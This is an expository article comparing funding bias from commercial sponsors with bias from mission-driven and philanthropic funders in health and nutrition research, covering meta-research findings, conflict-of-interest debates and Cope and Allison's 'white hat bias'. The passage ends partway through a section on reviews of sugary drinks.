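# Bias from mission-driven and philanthropic funders compared with commercial sponsors

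## What a funding effect is, and how a funder with a cause differs from one with a product

Companies, governments, charities and private foundations all fund studies in fields such as medicine and nutrition, and they often care about the results. Since the 1980s, researchers have checked whether findings tend to suit the funder, and they have usually found that they do when the funder is a company. Most of this research includes foundations and charities only as the independent funders with which companies are compared.

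A *funding effect* is a statistical association between who paid for a study and whether its results or conclusions suit the funder. Sheldon Krimsky, a scholar of science policy at Tufts University, traced the idea to the mid-1980s, when social scientists compared company-funded drug studies with related studies funded by nonprofit organisations or government agencies. Krimsky (2012) argued in *Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Bias Research?* that the association is only a symptom and that several things besides bias can produce it.

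A *commercial sponsor*, such as a trade body for beef producers, gains or loses money depending on what the research concludes. A *cause funder* is a foundation, advocacy group or donor that pays for research to advance a goal other than profit, such as getting people to eat less beef.

### How to compute a funding effect

The method belongs to meta-research, which uses other studies as its data. For example, in *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?*, Teimouri, Sievert and colleagues (2026) collected 500 studies from 2014 to 2023 on how eating meat affects human health. They sorted each study's conclusion as favourable to meat, unfavourable, or neutral and mixed. They learned only afterwards whether the study had a tie to the meat industry through its funding, an author's employer or a declared conflict of interest. Seventy-eight studies had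 such a tie, 323 had none, and 99 gave too little information to tell. Leaving out the unclear ones gives a two-by-two table.

| | Favourable conclusion | Any other conclusion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie to the meat industry | 54 | 24 | 78 |
| No tie | 28 | 295 | 323 |

The odds of a favourable conclusion are the number of favourable studies divided by the number of other studies. These odds are 54 / 24 = 2.25 for studies with an industry tie and 28 / 295 = 0.095 for studies without one. The odds ratio is 2.25 / 0.095, or about 23.7. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference between the two groups.

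Some of that gap might arise because the industry-tied group included more experiments and scored lower on a checklist of research quality. When Teimouri and colleagues adjusted for study design and quality, the odds ratio fell to 16.4, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) of 7.5 to 35.8.

They describe this as "16 times more likely", which misreads an odds ratio. In the table, 69% of the industry-tied studies reached a favourable conclusion, compared with 8.7% of the others, so the *risk ratio* (the ratio of those two percentages) is 8. Odds ratios and risk ratios are close only when the outcome is rare in both groups, and 69% is not rare. A risk ratio of 8 is still a very large funding effect, but anyone comparing fields needs to check which measure is in use, because the same data can yield a risk ratio of 8 and an odds ratio of 24.

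The model also did not adjust for country, or for the meat and disease each study examined. Lead authors were American in 62% of the industry-tied studies and 14% of the others.

### Where a funder can enter

The table does not show how the difference arose. A funder can influence a study at any stage from the first idea to the press release, and most ways of doing so involve no dishonesty about data.

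A funder's earliest influence is on the choice of question. Lisa Bero, a health-policy researcher at the University of Colorado, gave an example in a workshop talk published in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023). Five tobacco companies paid for research through a body named the Center for Indoor Air Research. Its peer-reviewed projects covered questions such as whether carpets gave off harmful gases or whether an office plant improved the air, but none dealt with secondhand smoke. Food companies have made similar choices. According to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* (2019), 40% of a set of food-industry projects concerned lack of exercise as a cause of ill health, while 10% concerned highly processed food. The exercise studies may all be sound, but the literature as a whole still ends up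 lopsided because other causes get less study.

The next influence is the choice of researcher, which the National Academies list among the ways any sponsor, including a philanthropy, can affect research. A funder can get agreeable findings by backing people who already share its view, or through pressure on people who hope for another grant.

A trial's design leaves more room for bias than outsiders tend to expect. López-Moreno and colleagues (2025) sorted trials of unprocessed red meat and heart-disease risk by what the comparison group ate. Red meat had a neutral effect in 16 of 23 trials against other animal proteins, but did worse in 7 of 10 against plant proteins. A beef producer who funds a trial comparing beef with chicken can therefore expect a reassuring result without anyone altering the data.

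The practices are harder to defend at the later stages of analysis and publication. Bero described what internal company documents revealed about 19 industry-sponsored trials of gabapentin, a drug then being tested for nerve pain. Seven were never published. In some of the published ones, an outcome that had reached statistical significance replaced the main outcome named in the protocol. The nutrition scientist Katan (2007) wrote in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* that contracts sometimes give the sponsor a veto over publication, and that even researchers who are free to publish may not want to antagonise a major sponsor.

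Lastly, funding can affect a paper's wording. *Spin* is reporting that makes results look stronger, weaker or different from what the data show. Spin matters because journalists and hurried readers go straight to the conclusion. Teimouri and colleagues coded only conclusions, so an unknown part of their odds ratio could come from spin on unremarkable results.

### The commercial record

The usual reference for medicine is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane systematic review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues. The review covers 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored drug or device studies with other studies. Industry-sponsored studies had favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often (confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). Their conclusions also matched their results less often, which points to spin.

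These risk ratios look tiny beside the meat figures, partly because a high baseline limits how large a risk ratio can be. If 60% of independent studies are favourable, the ratio cannot exceed 1.67. Even so, the drug effect is clearly smaller.

Poor methods do not explain the funding effect. The industry-funded studies did about as well as the others on randomisation, follow-up and selective reporting, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the standard checks for flawed trials miss an industry bias.

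Company-funded trials may show better results without any bias, because companies may fund trials of treatments that work better. One way to test this is to compare trials within a single meta-analysis, where all of them address much the same treatment and condition. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) pooled eight sets of such comparisons, covering 2,725 trials. It used a ratio of odds ratios, which divides the treatment effect in commercially funded trials by the effect in the rest, so a value below 1 means that treatments looked better in the company trials. The overall ratio was 0.95, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.06, which is compatible with no difference.

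The results differed when Nejstgaard and colleagues split the data by what each source had measured. For sources that recorded only commercial funding, the figure was 1.06, again compatible with no effect. For sources that assessed the risk that the funder influenced the trial, it was 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97), an exaggeration of about 12%. For example, if independent trials found that a drug cut the odds of death to 0.80 of their untreated level, trials at risk of funder influence would report about 0.70. The split was planned in advance, but this is a subgroup finding within an overall null result, and the researchers asked for confirmation.

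COMFIT (Commercial Funding in Trials), a larger project from an overlapping team, was set up to settle the matter with 4,936 trials. *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials* (Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues) reported a preliminary ratio of 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96) from the largest of the project's component datasets, which would be an exaggeration of about 10%. Intensive care seems to be an exception. *Industry-funded versus non-profit-funded critical care research* (Cristea and colleagues, 2018) found no sign that industry-funded trials in that field gave more favourable results.

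In nutrition the effects are larger, but there is less data. *Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles* (Lesser, Ebbeling and colleagues, 2007) examined 206 articles on soft drinks, juice and milk. Some reported interventional studies, in which researchers exposed people or human tissue to the drink and measured the response. None of the 16 interventional studies funded entirely by industry reached an unfavourable conclusion, compared with seven of the 19 without industry funding. Across all types of article, the odds ratio for a favourable conclusion was 7.61, but the interval was so wide (1.27 to 45.73) that the true effect could be slight or very large.

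Katan, commenting on the study, pointed out that five of the articles were about outbreaks of food poisoning, which no drinks company would pay to investigate. These articles inflate the overall association without any bias in the ordinary sense. But outbreak investigations are not interventions, so his objection doesn't affect the contrast between 0 of 16 and 7 of 19 among intervention studies.

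The most telling evidence on commercial sponsors comes from a small sample of 31 published reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect body weight. Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero (2016) sorted these reviews by funder in *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship*. Sweetener makers funded some of the reviews, and their competitors in the sugar and water businesses funded others.

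| Who paid for the review | Reviews | Favourable results | Favourable conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweetener industry | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Competitor industries | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Government | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| Private non-profit | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| No funder disclosed | 13 | 0 | 8 |

Mandrioli and colleagues combined the bottom three rows into a non-industry group, in which 1 of 23 reviews had favourable results, compared with 3 of the 4 funded by sweetener makers. That contrast is less reliable than it looks, because 9 of the 23 had results too unclear to classify and 13 named no funder. Eight of those 13 had authors with undisclosed ties to the food industry. When Mandrioli and colleagues excluded the 13, the risk ratio for favourable results fell from 17.25 to 7.5.

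The comparison between the sweetener industry and its competitors is cleaner. All four sweetener-funded reviews reached conclusions favourable to sweeteners, and all four competitor-funded reviews reached unfavourable ones. If funding made no difference, the chance that all four favourable conclusions would fall among the sweetener-funded reviews is about 1 in 70. Companies may fund research on products that happen to be good, but that can't explain both sets of results, because the product was the same. Eight reviews are very few, but conclusions that reverse with the sponsor's interest are the pattern to look for with any funder whose interest is clear.

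### What changes when the funder has a cause

It is often unclear what a funder with a cause wants a study to find. A funder's *preferred conclusion* is the finding that would best serve its product or cause. A sweetener maker's preferred conclusion follows from what it sells. A foundation sells nothing, so an outsider has to infer its preferred conclusion from its mission statement, earlier grants or campaigns. Sometimes this is easy, as when a foundation that wants people to eat less beef funds a trial of whether beef raises cholesterol. But if the trial found that a small cut in beef-eating brings most of the health benefit, that would help a campaign for modest change and hurt a campaign for abolition. Unless someone wrote down beforehand which of these the foundation wanted, either this result or the opposite one can count as suiting it.

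A funder with no product to sell also stands to lose different things by being wrong. Some people trust philanthropic money more for this reason. Others warn of *white hat bias*, the distortion of research information to serve ends seen as righteous.

Meta-research has mostly categorised philanthropic funders as neutral. Lesser and colleagues coded independent foundations and philanthropies as having "no relationship" to the product under study, meaning no commercial interest in it. Teimouri and colleagues put philanthropies and nonprofit organisations under "nonindustry", together with universities and governments. This is reasonable for a study of commercial bias, but a nutrition study paid for by an anti-meat foundation would then sit in the comparison group. If there were many such studies and they leaned against meat, the odds ratio would reflect bias in both groups, and a reader could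 not tell how much of it to attribute to the meat industry.

Disclosure rules also distinguish financial interests from loyalty to a cause. The US regulation on objectivity in federally funded health research, which Krimsky (2010) discusses in *Combating the Funding Effect in Science*, aims to prevent bias from "any conflicting financial interest of an Investigator". That wording does not cover an investigator's loyalty to a movement. The share of surveyed journals with conflict-of-interest policies rose from 16% in 1997 to about 85% in 2009, but their requirements vary widely. Some require disclosure of "financial or other" relationships, while others list only financial ones.

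Krimsky thought money deserved closer scrutiny than advocacy because it was easier to hide, whereas a scientist's ties to advocacy groups usually show in their writings and public activities. That is a fair point about authors but a weaker one about funders, since a grant from a foundation with a bland name tells the reader little about what the foundation is for. The current reporting standard for clinical trials, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, asks authors to name every funder and state its role in the trial. One of its model statements names two charities, Plan International and the Wellcome Trust, alongside the United Nations AIDS programme, and adds that the funders had no part in design, analysis or publication. It doesn't include what the funders were hoping for. The companion standard for trial protocols, *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, does acknowledge that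 different types of funders differ in their agenda, their reasons for funding a trial and how likely they are to influence it.

Not every funder is clearly commercial or mission-driven. Lesser and colleagues classed the US National Dairy Council as industry, although it is a nonprofit, because it exists to serve dairy producers. The American Diabetes Association is harder to classify because it has a cause but also takes support from companies that make or sell artificial sweeteners. Mandrioli and colleagues coded it as a non-profit, then reran their analysis counting it as part of the sweetener industry. The link between industry money and favourable findings held in both analyses, but all three of their "private non-profit" reviews had reached conclusions favourable to sweeteners, and at least two had authors with food-industry ties.

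## The view that financial interests are a separate and greater problem

Some researchers defend conflict-of-interest rules that cover money but not beliefs. They argue that everyone who studies a subject has opinions about it, but only some take money from a company that profits from a particular answer. On this view, a foundation's commitment to its cause is less worrying than a company's interest in sales.

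The US Institute of Medicine defines a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's judgement about a primary one. A researcher's primary interest is to give the public a valid answer. A consulting fee is a secondary interest, and both sides agree that it can create a conflict. They disagree about *non-financial interests*, meaning beliefs, loyalties, career stakes and moral commitments that could sway a judgement without payment.

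### Bero and Grundy's three tests

Lisa Bero, who described the unpublished gabapentin trials, and her colleague Quinn Grundy made the best-known case for keeping financial and nonfinancial interests apart. In *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (2016), they proposed three rules of thumb for telling a conflict of interest from an ordinary interest.

A conflict of interest is something a person could in theory get rid of. A researcher can sell shares in a company but can't undo years of training in a discipline. If the only remedy is to exclude the person, Bero and Grundy regard the interest as part of that person's role or identity rather than as a conflict.

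A financial conflict also pushes in a consistent direction, because company money tends to favour the company, whereas a scientist who wants fame can find it on either side of a question. Bero and Grundy point out that climate scientists and climate-change deniers have become equally well known. The financial pattern they describe appeared in 2005, when a panel advising the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) voted on the safety of three COX-2 inhibitors, a type of painkiller. According to Public Citizen, a consumer watchdog, 93% of the votes cast by members who had taken consulting fees from the makers favoured the drugs, compared with 56% of the other votes. Companies may hire doctors who already like their products, so the gap doesn't prove that the fees changed anyone's vote.

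Finally, Bero and Grundy compare sponsorship to a "megaphone" that spreads one set of interests across a whole field, whereas a researcher's beliefs affect that researcher's own work. They cite Coca-Cola, whose funding turned obesity research towards exercise and away from diet.

Bero and Grundy treat personal relationships as conflicts of interest, although their position is often taken to be that only money counts. Someone reviewing a friend's grant application can step aside, and the direction of the likely bias is obvious. They consider such cases less serious because the effects rarely spread beyond the immediate situation.

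Proponents of this view also see some value in strong beliefs, which can lead someone to pursue an idea long enough for others to examine it. Excluding everyone with a known opinion would leave decisions to people who also have opinions but appear neutral. For a grant panel, proponents would recruit members with opposing views and ask each to state their position in writing. They would require members with a relevant financial tie to leave the discussion.

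Marc Rodwin, a professor of health law, reached a similar conclusion from legal history in *Should we try to manage non-financial interests?*, a published debate with Wiersma, Kerridge and colleagues (2018). The idea of a conflict of interest comes from the law on fiduciaries, people entrusted to act for someone else. The law bars them from using their position for their own financial gain. It also recognises divided loyalties, as when a doctor enrols a patient in the doctor's own trial. But it has never treated every source of bias as a conflict, and Rodwin thinks doing so would make the term another word for bias. Like Krimsky, he thinks beliefs are easier to spot than financial ties, and he adds that opponents can answer them in print.

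### How companies can use the idea

Bero and Grundy also worry that talk of non-financial conflicts helps companies. They begin with a lifelong smoker's lawsuit against Imperial Tobacco, in which a Scottish judge ruled for the company in 2005. He considered the company's well-paid expert witnesses less biased than the smoker's unpaid ones, because the latter had devoted their careers to the research. By that reasoning, the people who know most about a product's harms are the least fit to testify about them.

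The journalist Lenzer (2016) collected similar cases from FDA panels in *When is a point of view a conflict of interest?* The cardiologist Sanjay Kaul had studied the blood-thinning drug prasugrel and found safety problems. Four days before a panel met to review the drug in 2009, its maker, Eli Lilly, called the FDA to object that he had an "intellectual bias". Two days later the FDA withdrew his invitation, though an official denied that the call was the reason.

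In 2011 the FDA stopped Sidney Wolfe, a physician at Public Citizen, from voting on the contraceptive Yaz because he had already advised against using it. Five members with current or pending ties to the manufacturer stayed on the panel. The panel voted 15 to 11 that the drug's benefits exceeded its harms, and Lenzer reported that the vote would have gone the other way without the members with financial ties.

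Lenzer asked the FDA whether it had ever excluded an expert for supporting a product. The agency said it couldn't disclose names, and did not answer when she asked whether any such case existed. Its failure to answer suggests there may have been none, but critics of the FDA selected the known cases, and nobody outside the agency can count the rest. The known cases also show that the FDA applied a rule unfairly, not that beliefs distort research. A regulator could avoid the unfairness by excluding a drug's committed supporters as readily as its critics, though it might then run short of experts.

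### The reply from Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth

Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth, bioethicists at the University of Sydney, where Bero and Grundy also worked, answered them a year later in *The dangers of neglecting non-financial conflicts of interest in health and medicine* (2017). They argued that financial and non-financial interests differ in no meaningful way conceptually and in few ways practically. They thought the fear that discussing non-financial interests would distract people from financial ties came from "anxiety rather than evidence". That is too dismissive, since Lenzer had already published her cases. In the later debate, Wiersma and her colleagues themselves said it was concerning that the FDA might exclude people with safety concerns while admitting people with financial ties.

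Their answers to the three tests are stronger. They accept that people can't set a belief aside on request, but point out that there are remedies short of exclusion. A committee member deciding whether to subsidise a drug for a disease he has can declare that he has it, and the committee can discuss it or limit his vote. They also argue that the right way to manage an interest doesn't settle what kind of interest it is. This seems correct, because although it is useful for an editor to know whether a bias can be removed, one that can't be removed can still mislead readers.

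Even some non-financial interests pass the test. For example, an unpaid seat on a campaign group's board is easy to give up, and it might fall under Rodwin's category of divided loyalties.

Financial interests are also harder to measure than their critics suggest. Wiersma and colleagues note that even small gifts can change attitudes, so the size of a gift is a poor guide to its influence. A declaration that a doctor "receives funding" from a company could mean thousands of dollars in personal fees or a payment to a departmental fund.

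Nobody can predict which way belief in general will bias a field, but it is often easy to predict which way a particular belief will bias a person. *A literature review of non-financial conflicts of interest in healthcare research* (Bauer, Orchard and colleagues, 2025) describes three papers about methods of abortion that Sage journals retracted. The lead author and several co-authors had connections with anti-abortion organisations but had declared no conflict of interest. After publication, reviewers found flawed methods, errors in the analysis and misleading presentation of data. Anyone who had known about the connections could have guessed which way any errors would lean.

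Bero and Grundy's argument is stronger when applied to whole fields, because researchers with opposing beliefs may correct one another. But that requires both sides to be present and have funding. A funder that supports only people who share its view weakens this correction, even if they are all honest.

Wiersma and colleagues give two examples of how far non-financial interests can reach. One is the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left African-American men with syphilis untreated to satisfy scientific curiosity. The other is the influence of Christian beliefs about embryos on US policy, which denied public money to embryonic stem cell research. Tuskegee shows that people can do terrible things without a profit motive, but it is not an example of a slanted finding. The stem cell case is more relevant because a moral belief affected what an entire field could study. But the belief had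 this effect through control of public funds, so the case also supports Bero and Grundy's view that a belief needs money or power behind it to reach far.

The bioethicists' last objection is that money and other motives are hard to separate. In the debate with Rodwin, Wiersma and colleagues remarked that a $1,000 fee for joining a company's advisory board must matter less to a well-paid doctor than the status of being invited. The EXCEL trial illustrates the difficulty. It compared stents, which cardiologists insert, with bypass operations, which surgeons perform, as treatments for a narrowed heart artery. After five years more patients had died in the stent group, although the main combined outcome of death, stroke and heart attack showed no difference. *Non-financial conflicts of interest in medicine* (Van Beersel Krejčíková, Korfitsen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the manuscript played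 down the extra deaths and that the chair of the trial's surgical committee resigned. It presents the case as one of loyalty to a medical specialty. But a stent manufacturer sponsored the trial, and some of the trial's authors worked for the company or had financial ties to it, so an outsider can't tell how much of the wording to blame on money and how much on specialty loyalty.

### Opinion and evidence in the literature

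Wiersma and her colleagues hold the majority view by a simple count of publications. Bauer and colleagues reviewed 206 papers on non-financial conflicts in health research and found that 198 treated such interests as true conflicts, seven disagreed and one took no position.

The count is weak evidence of who is right. Of the 206 papers, 93 were editorials, letters, commentaries or similar opinion pieces. Another 43 were quantitative, but these measured whether journals had disclosure policies and whether authors followed them. Only six papers discussed actual instances of a non-financial conflict in research or publishing. Bauer and colleagues also acknowledge that they searched for papers indexed under "conflict of interest", which would tend to miss papers by writers who don't consider beliefs a conflict of interest.

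Wiersma's group published a similar review in 2024, and neither team knew about the other until both had finished. Bauer and colleagues report that this scoping review (a survey of what people have written on a subject) covered 190 papers, 72 of which were also among the 206. Of the 190 papers, 55% supported some management of non-financial conflicts and 11% opposed it. Wiersma's group listed its own record of arguing for one side as a limitation.

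Neither review found an agreed definition. *Understanding “interests”* (Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth, 2025) lists conflicts arising from beliefs, careers, personal relationships and the desire for status. These have little in common except that none is a payment, so a study of whether friendship sways peer reviewers can't show whether a foundation's convictions sway its grantees.

Van Beersel Krejčíková and colleagues concluded that evidence on the effects of non-financial interests is limited. It comes mainly from a small number of observational studies of varying quality, and other researchers have rarely replicated the results. In a set of 200 clinical trials, 57% disclosed financial interests and 4% disclosed non-financial ones, but this could mean either that non-financial interests are rarer or that authors seldom report them.

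The evidence that commercial money biases research is much stronger than the evidence that belief does, which is a good reason to act on commercial money first. But so few people have measured the effects of belief that the weaker evidence gives little reason to think it harmless.

### The donor's interest and the grantee's interest

Much of the argument is about researchers' own beliefs, but a study paid for by a foundation can involve both a non-financial interest on the donor's side and a financial one on the grantee's. The donor gains no money from the study but wants a result that helps the cause. The grantee, who may or may not share the cause, receives a salary or a laboratory budget and may hope for another grant.

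Writers on conflicts of interest classify a grantee's interests differently. Rodwin listed the wish to stay on good terms with possible future funders among intellectual commitments, next to loyalty to a theory. He limited his list of legal conflicts to things like shares, patents and income from a firm that stands to profit. Van Beersel Krejčíková and colleagues name research funding as a typical financial interest. A researcher who depends on foundation grants would therefore have a financial interest under their classification, but under Rodwin's the hope of renewal would count as an intellectual commitment.

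Official rules are no more consistent. *Managing Conflicts of Interest*, a study of the clinical guideline programme at the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, includes definitions the institute has used. Under these definitions, a personal financial interest involves payment connected with a product's maker or its industry, and holding office in an advocacy group is a non-financial interest. A personal fee from a foundation that campaigns against the product seems to fit neither description.

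The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose rules many journals follow, comes closer to treating all funders alike. A draft of its disclosure form asked about grants from any "public, private, for-profit or not-for-profit entity". ICMJE's *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest* warns authors against agreements that let any sponsor, commercial or non-profit, interfere with their access to data or their freedom to publish. Yet the same guidance, in wording that predates a revision in January 2026, suggests one safeguard only for studies whose funder has a "proprietary or financial interest in the outcome". For those studies, editors may ask authors to sign a statement that they had full access to the data and take responsibility for the analysis. A study funded by a foundation that strongly prefers one conclusion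 but has no financial stake would not prompt that request.

Bero and Grundy's examples of sponsorship are commercial, but their tests don't depend on the sponsor making a profit. A researcher can turn down a foundation's grant, and a large foundation can spread one viewpoint across a field as effectively as a company can. Its money will push in a consistent direction only if the foundation clearly prefers one conclusion. If it does, the tests that exclude a scientist's private beliefs would count its grants as a conflict of interest.

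In company-funded research, both the sponsor and the researcher have money at stake, so the large effects of commercial funding can't show how much each interest contributes. Foundation grants should produce a similar effect if it comes mostly from researchers' dependence on their funders, but may not if it comes mostly from the sponsor's pursuit of profit.

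## The view that righteous causes distort research too

Mark Cope and David Allison, obesity researchers at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, argued that researchers' beliefs had biased their own field. In their view, so many of their colleagues regarded sugary drinks as harmful and breastfeeding as protective that papers overstated the evidence on both.

In *White Hat Bias*, Cope and Allison (2010) used the term for any distortion "in the service of what may be perceived to be righteous ends", whether or not the cause was mistaken. The name comes from the heroes of Hollywood Westerns, who tended to wear white hats. Even if sugary drinks are as harmful as campaigners believe, a scientist who exaggerates a trial's results to prove it is still distorting the evidence.

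### How later papers cited two trials

Cope and Allison looked for trials that gave later authors a choice of what to report. They picked two frequently cited trials on whether young people gain less weight when they cut down on sugary drinks. Each had both statistically significant and non-significant results.

James and colleagues (2004) ran a teaching programme called "Ditch the Fizz" in British schools. *A systematic review investigating interventions that can help reduce consumption* reports that over a year the share of children who were overweight or obese rose by 7.5 percentage points in the comparison group and fell by 0.2 points in the group that had the lessons. But the trial found no significant effect on continuous measures of obesity, such as average body mass index (weight adjusted for height). Both results can be true, because a small change in weight can move many children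 across the threshold for overweight. Two years after the programme ended, the difference in overweight had disappeared.

Ebbeling and colleagues (2006) studied 103 adolescents for 25 weeks. They delivered artificially sweetened drinks to the homes of one group and left the other to its usual habits. *Artificial Sweetened Beverages and Pediatric Obesity* reports no significant difference in weight between the groups. But heavier participants benefited more from the deliveries.

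Cope and Allison then reviewed 165 papers that cited the James trial and 41 that cited the Ebbeling trial, according to FoodNavigator-USA's *Study claims obesity research is distorted* (2009), a trade-press report on their paper. They recorded whether each described the obesity findings accurately. The blog post *Do Scientists Mislead?* quotes their results.

| How the citing paper described the trial | James trial | Ebbeling trial |
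|---|---|---|
| Overstated the benefit of cutting down | 84.3% | 66.7% |
| Understated it | 3.5% | 0% |
| Described it accurately | 12.7% | 33% |

The percentages can't be shares of all 165 and 41 papers. Four papers understated the James trial, and four is 3.5% of about 115, not 165. No whole number of papers out of 41 comes to 66.7%. Presumably Cope and Allison excluded papers that cited the trials for some other reason. If so, about 97 papers overstated the James trial.

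That imbalance is the strongest part of their evidence, since careless reading alone should produce mistakes in both directions. It is a little weaker than 97 separate misjudgements would be, because authors often copy a description from an earlier paper without checking the trial.

The overstatements also varied in seriousness. Some papers were wrong, crediting a trial with an effect on a continuous measure when it had found none. Others were less misleading. An author who mentioned only the fall in overweight children, for example, would have reported something true but incomplete. People on both sides evidently find mixed results hard to summarise. FoodNavigator-USA itself told readers that neither trial had found a statistically significant relationship between soft drinks and weight, which leaves out the James trial's result on overweight.

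### Missing studies and lopsided plots

Cope and Allison also looked for *publication bias*, where studies with unwelcome or dull results never reach a journal. They examined how published estimates for drinks and for breastfeeding varied with each study's precision, which depends largely on how many people took part.

Suppose that sugary drinks had no effect on weight and that 20 teams each ran a small study of them. By chance, about ten teams would find that people who drank more of them were heavier, and about ten would find the opposite. If the second group never published, readers would see only the ten small studies that seemed to show that the drinks cause weight gain. A very large study would still find an effect close to zero, because chance sways the results less when more people are studied.

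A *funnel plot* shows this kind of gap by plotting each study's estimate on the horizontal axis against its precision on the vertical axis. Large studies should cluster near the top, with small ones spreading evenly to both sides below. An empty bottom corner suggests that small studies with those results were done but not published.

Cope and Allison concluded that the literature on sugary drinks favoured studies with significant associations. *Does White Hat Bias Confound Obesity Research?* (2009), an obesity physician's account of their paper, reports that the problem seemed worse in research without industry sponsors. If so, comparisons between company-funded and independent studies would exaggerate the bias in company-funded work, because some of the gap would come from independent studies missing from the literature.

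Funnel plots are easy to over-read, however. *The association between breastfeeding and childhood obesity*, a meta-analysis, found a lopsided plot, but the lopsidedness was not statistically significant in two standard tests (p = 0.16 and p = 0.25). It also found that the odds of obesity were 10% lower in children breastfed for under three months and 21% lower in those breastfed for seven months or more. Missing studies could inflate the overall benefit without producing such a steady gradient. A gradient might appear, though, if mothers who breastfeed for longer also feed their children differently later.

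Small studies can also give larger estimates because their methods are worse or their participants differ. Even when studies are missing, the plot doesn't show why. Companies withhold disappointing results too, as the seven unpublished gabapentin trials showed, and journal editors in any field may prefer a positive finding to a null one.

### Zeal as a conjecture

Cope and Allison thought the distortion might come from "righteous zeal" and indignation at certain aspects of industry. They said obesity researchers had "demonized" some supposed causes, such as fast food and formula milk, and "sanctified" some supposed remedies, such as fruit and vegetables or walking trails. Cope and Allison worried that scientists were therefore unconsciously allowing themselves to break their own rules about faithful reporting.

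They measured the wording of citations and the spread of published estimates. In their abstract, they acknowledge that zeal was a conjecture and allow for "other factors". An author who wants to justify a new study of soft drinks has a reason to make earlier results sound impressive, even without any anger at Coca-Cola.

A later citation analysis makes the motive harder to infer. *White hat bias*, an entry in the online reference work Catalog of Bias, describes how 437 articles cited a trial of the antiviral drug remdesivir for COVID-19. Of these, 55.8% reported only benefits and 6.4% only harms. Catalog of Bias considers this consistent with white hat bias, since people badly wanted a treatment to work, but says optimism and editors' priorities during the pandemic could also explain it. Remdesivir was also a commercial product, so the lopsided citations served its maker's interests. If scientists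 overstate a trial when doing so serves both a good cause and a company, lopsided citations about soft drinks are weak evidence of hostility to industry.

A better test would record what authors believed before they wrote, as psychotherapy researchers have tried to do when studying the *allegiance effect*, the tendency of investigators to find that their favoured therapy works best. It would also include trials with mixed results that would help an industry if exaggerated. If authors exaggerated those results just as often, a general preference for positive results would explain the pattern better than righteousness.

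Cope and Allison also gave examples from press releases, which are weaker evidence because they chose the examples themselves. In one, they criticised a press release and a news story about a policy brief from the University of California, Los Angeles, and a public-health advocacy centre. Henry Herrera, who ran a research and education centre in Rochester, New York, disputed this example in FoodNavigator-USA's *Distortion in obesity research* (2009), a collection of readers' replies. He said that the brief and its press release had carefully limited their findings to California, and that the sweeping generalisation came from a short post on another website. He proposed the name "Gray Hat Bias" for distortions like the one he saw in Cope and Allison's paper.

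Use of the label has since grown faster than measurement of the bias. *The impact of investigator bias in nutrition research* applies the label to strong opinions about ultra-processed food, but adds that media attention may be driving some of those opinions.

### Allison's own funders

In their paper, Cope and Allison disclosed grants, fees and donations from many food, drink and drug companies, and from government and nonprofit bodies. Some of these funders had interests in sweetened drinks or breastfeeding. Cope had recently taken a job with Solae, a maker of soy ingredients. Allison told FoodNavigator-USA that none of his industry contacts had prompted the research.

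Harris and Patrick (2011) reported in *Is 'Big Food's' Big Money Influencing the Science of Nutrition?*, an ABC News investigation, that Allison had financial ties to Coca-Cola, Pepsi and the American Beverage Association, the drinks industry's trade body. The International Formula Council had funded a 2008 paper in which he questioned the World Health Organization's claim that breastfeeding lowers a child's risk of obesity. So businesses with a stake in each of the two subjects had supported Allison.

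Harris and Patrick also reported that the New York Restaurant Association had paid Allison for an affidavit against a city rule requiring calorie counts on menus. He signed it as president-elect of the Obesity Society, and the resulting controversy led him to resign from that position.

The drinks industry welcomed the idea of white hat bias, which suited its interests well. In *Top obesity researcher charges bias in beverage and breastfeeding articles*, the American Beverage Association, a trade body, introduced Allison as one of the nation's most respected obesity experts and repeated the citation figures.

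The funding doesn't alter the counts, which anyone can check by rereading the papers that cited the two trials. It matters more for the choice of what to count. Cope and Allison tested two claims, one that hurt drinks companies and one that hurt formula makers, and found exaggeration in both. Their results don't show how often scientists exaggerate claims that help companies. The tobacco companies' research on carpets and office plants was selective in the same way.

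Allison's later funding also shows how hard it can be to tell in which direction a researcher's funding might bias him. A disclosure in *Questions on ‘Intervention effects of a kindergarten-based health promotion programme’* lists personal payments to him from the Laura and John Arnold Foundation and Weight Watchers, and research or educational funds to his university from the dairy and potato industries. The Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation and the US National Institutes of Health supported the paper itself.

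Other writers have claimed more for white hat bias than the evidence supports. The journalist Nina Teicholz, criticising the committee that advises on US dietary guidelines, wrote in the *BMJ* in 2015 that white hat bias was probably a far greater influence than industry funding. Marion Nestle, who had served on an earlier committee, objected in *Never a dull moment* (2015) that the phrase came from authors who reported food-industry money themselves. She also corrected Teicholz's statement that members did not have to declare conflicts of interest. More fundamentally, Cope and Allison never compared the size of white hat bias with that of commercial bias, so their work can't show which is greater.

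### Reviews that disagree about the same drinks

Reviews of sugary drinks and weight allow such a comparison. Bes-Rastrollo, Schulze and colleagues (2013), in *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Reporting Bias*, collected 17 systematic reviews, which search the literature by a stated method. One review reached different conclusions for adults and children, making 18 conclusions. Two researchers classified each conclusion without knowing who had funded the review or what financial ties its authors had.

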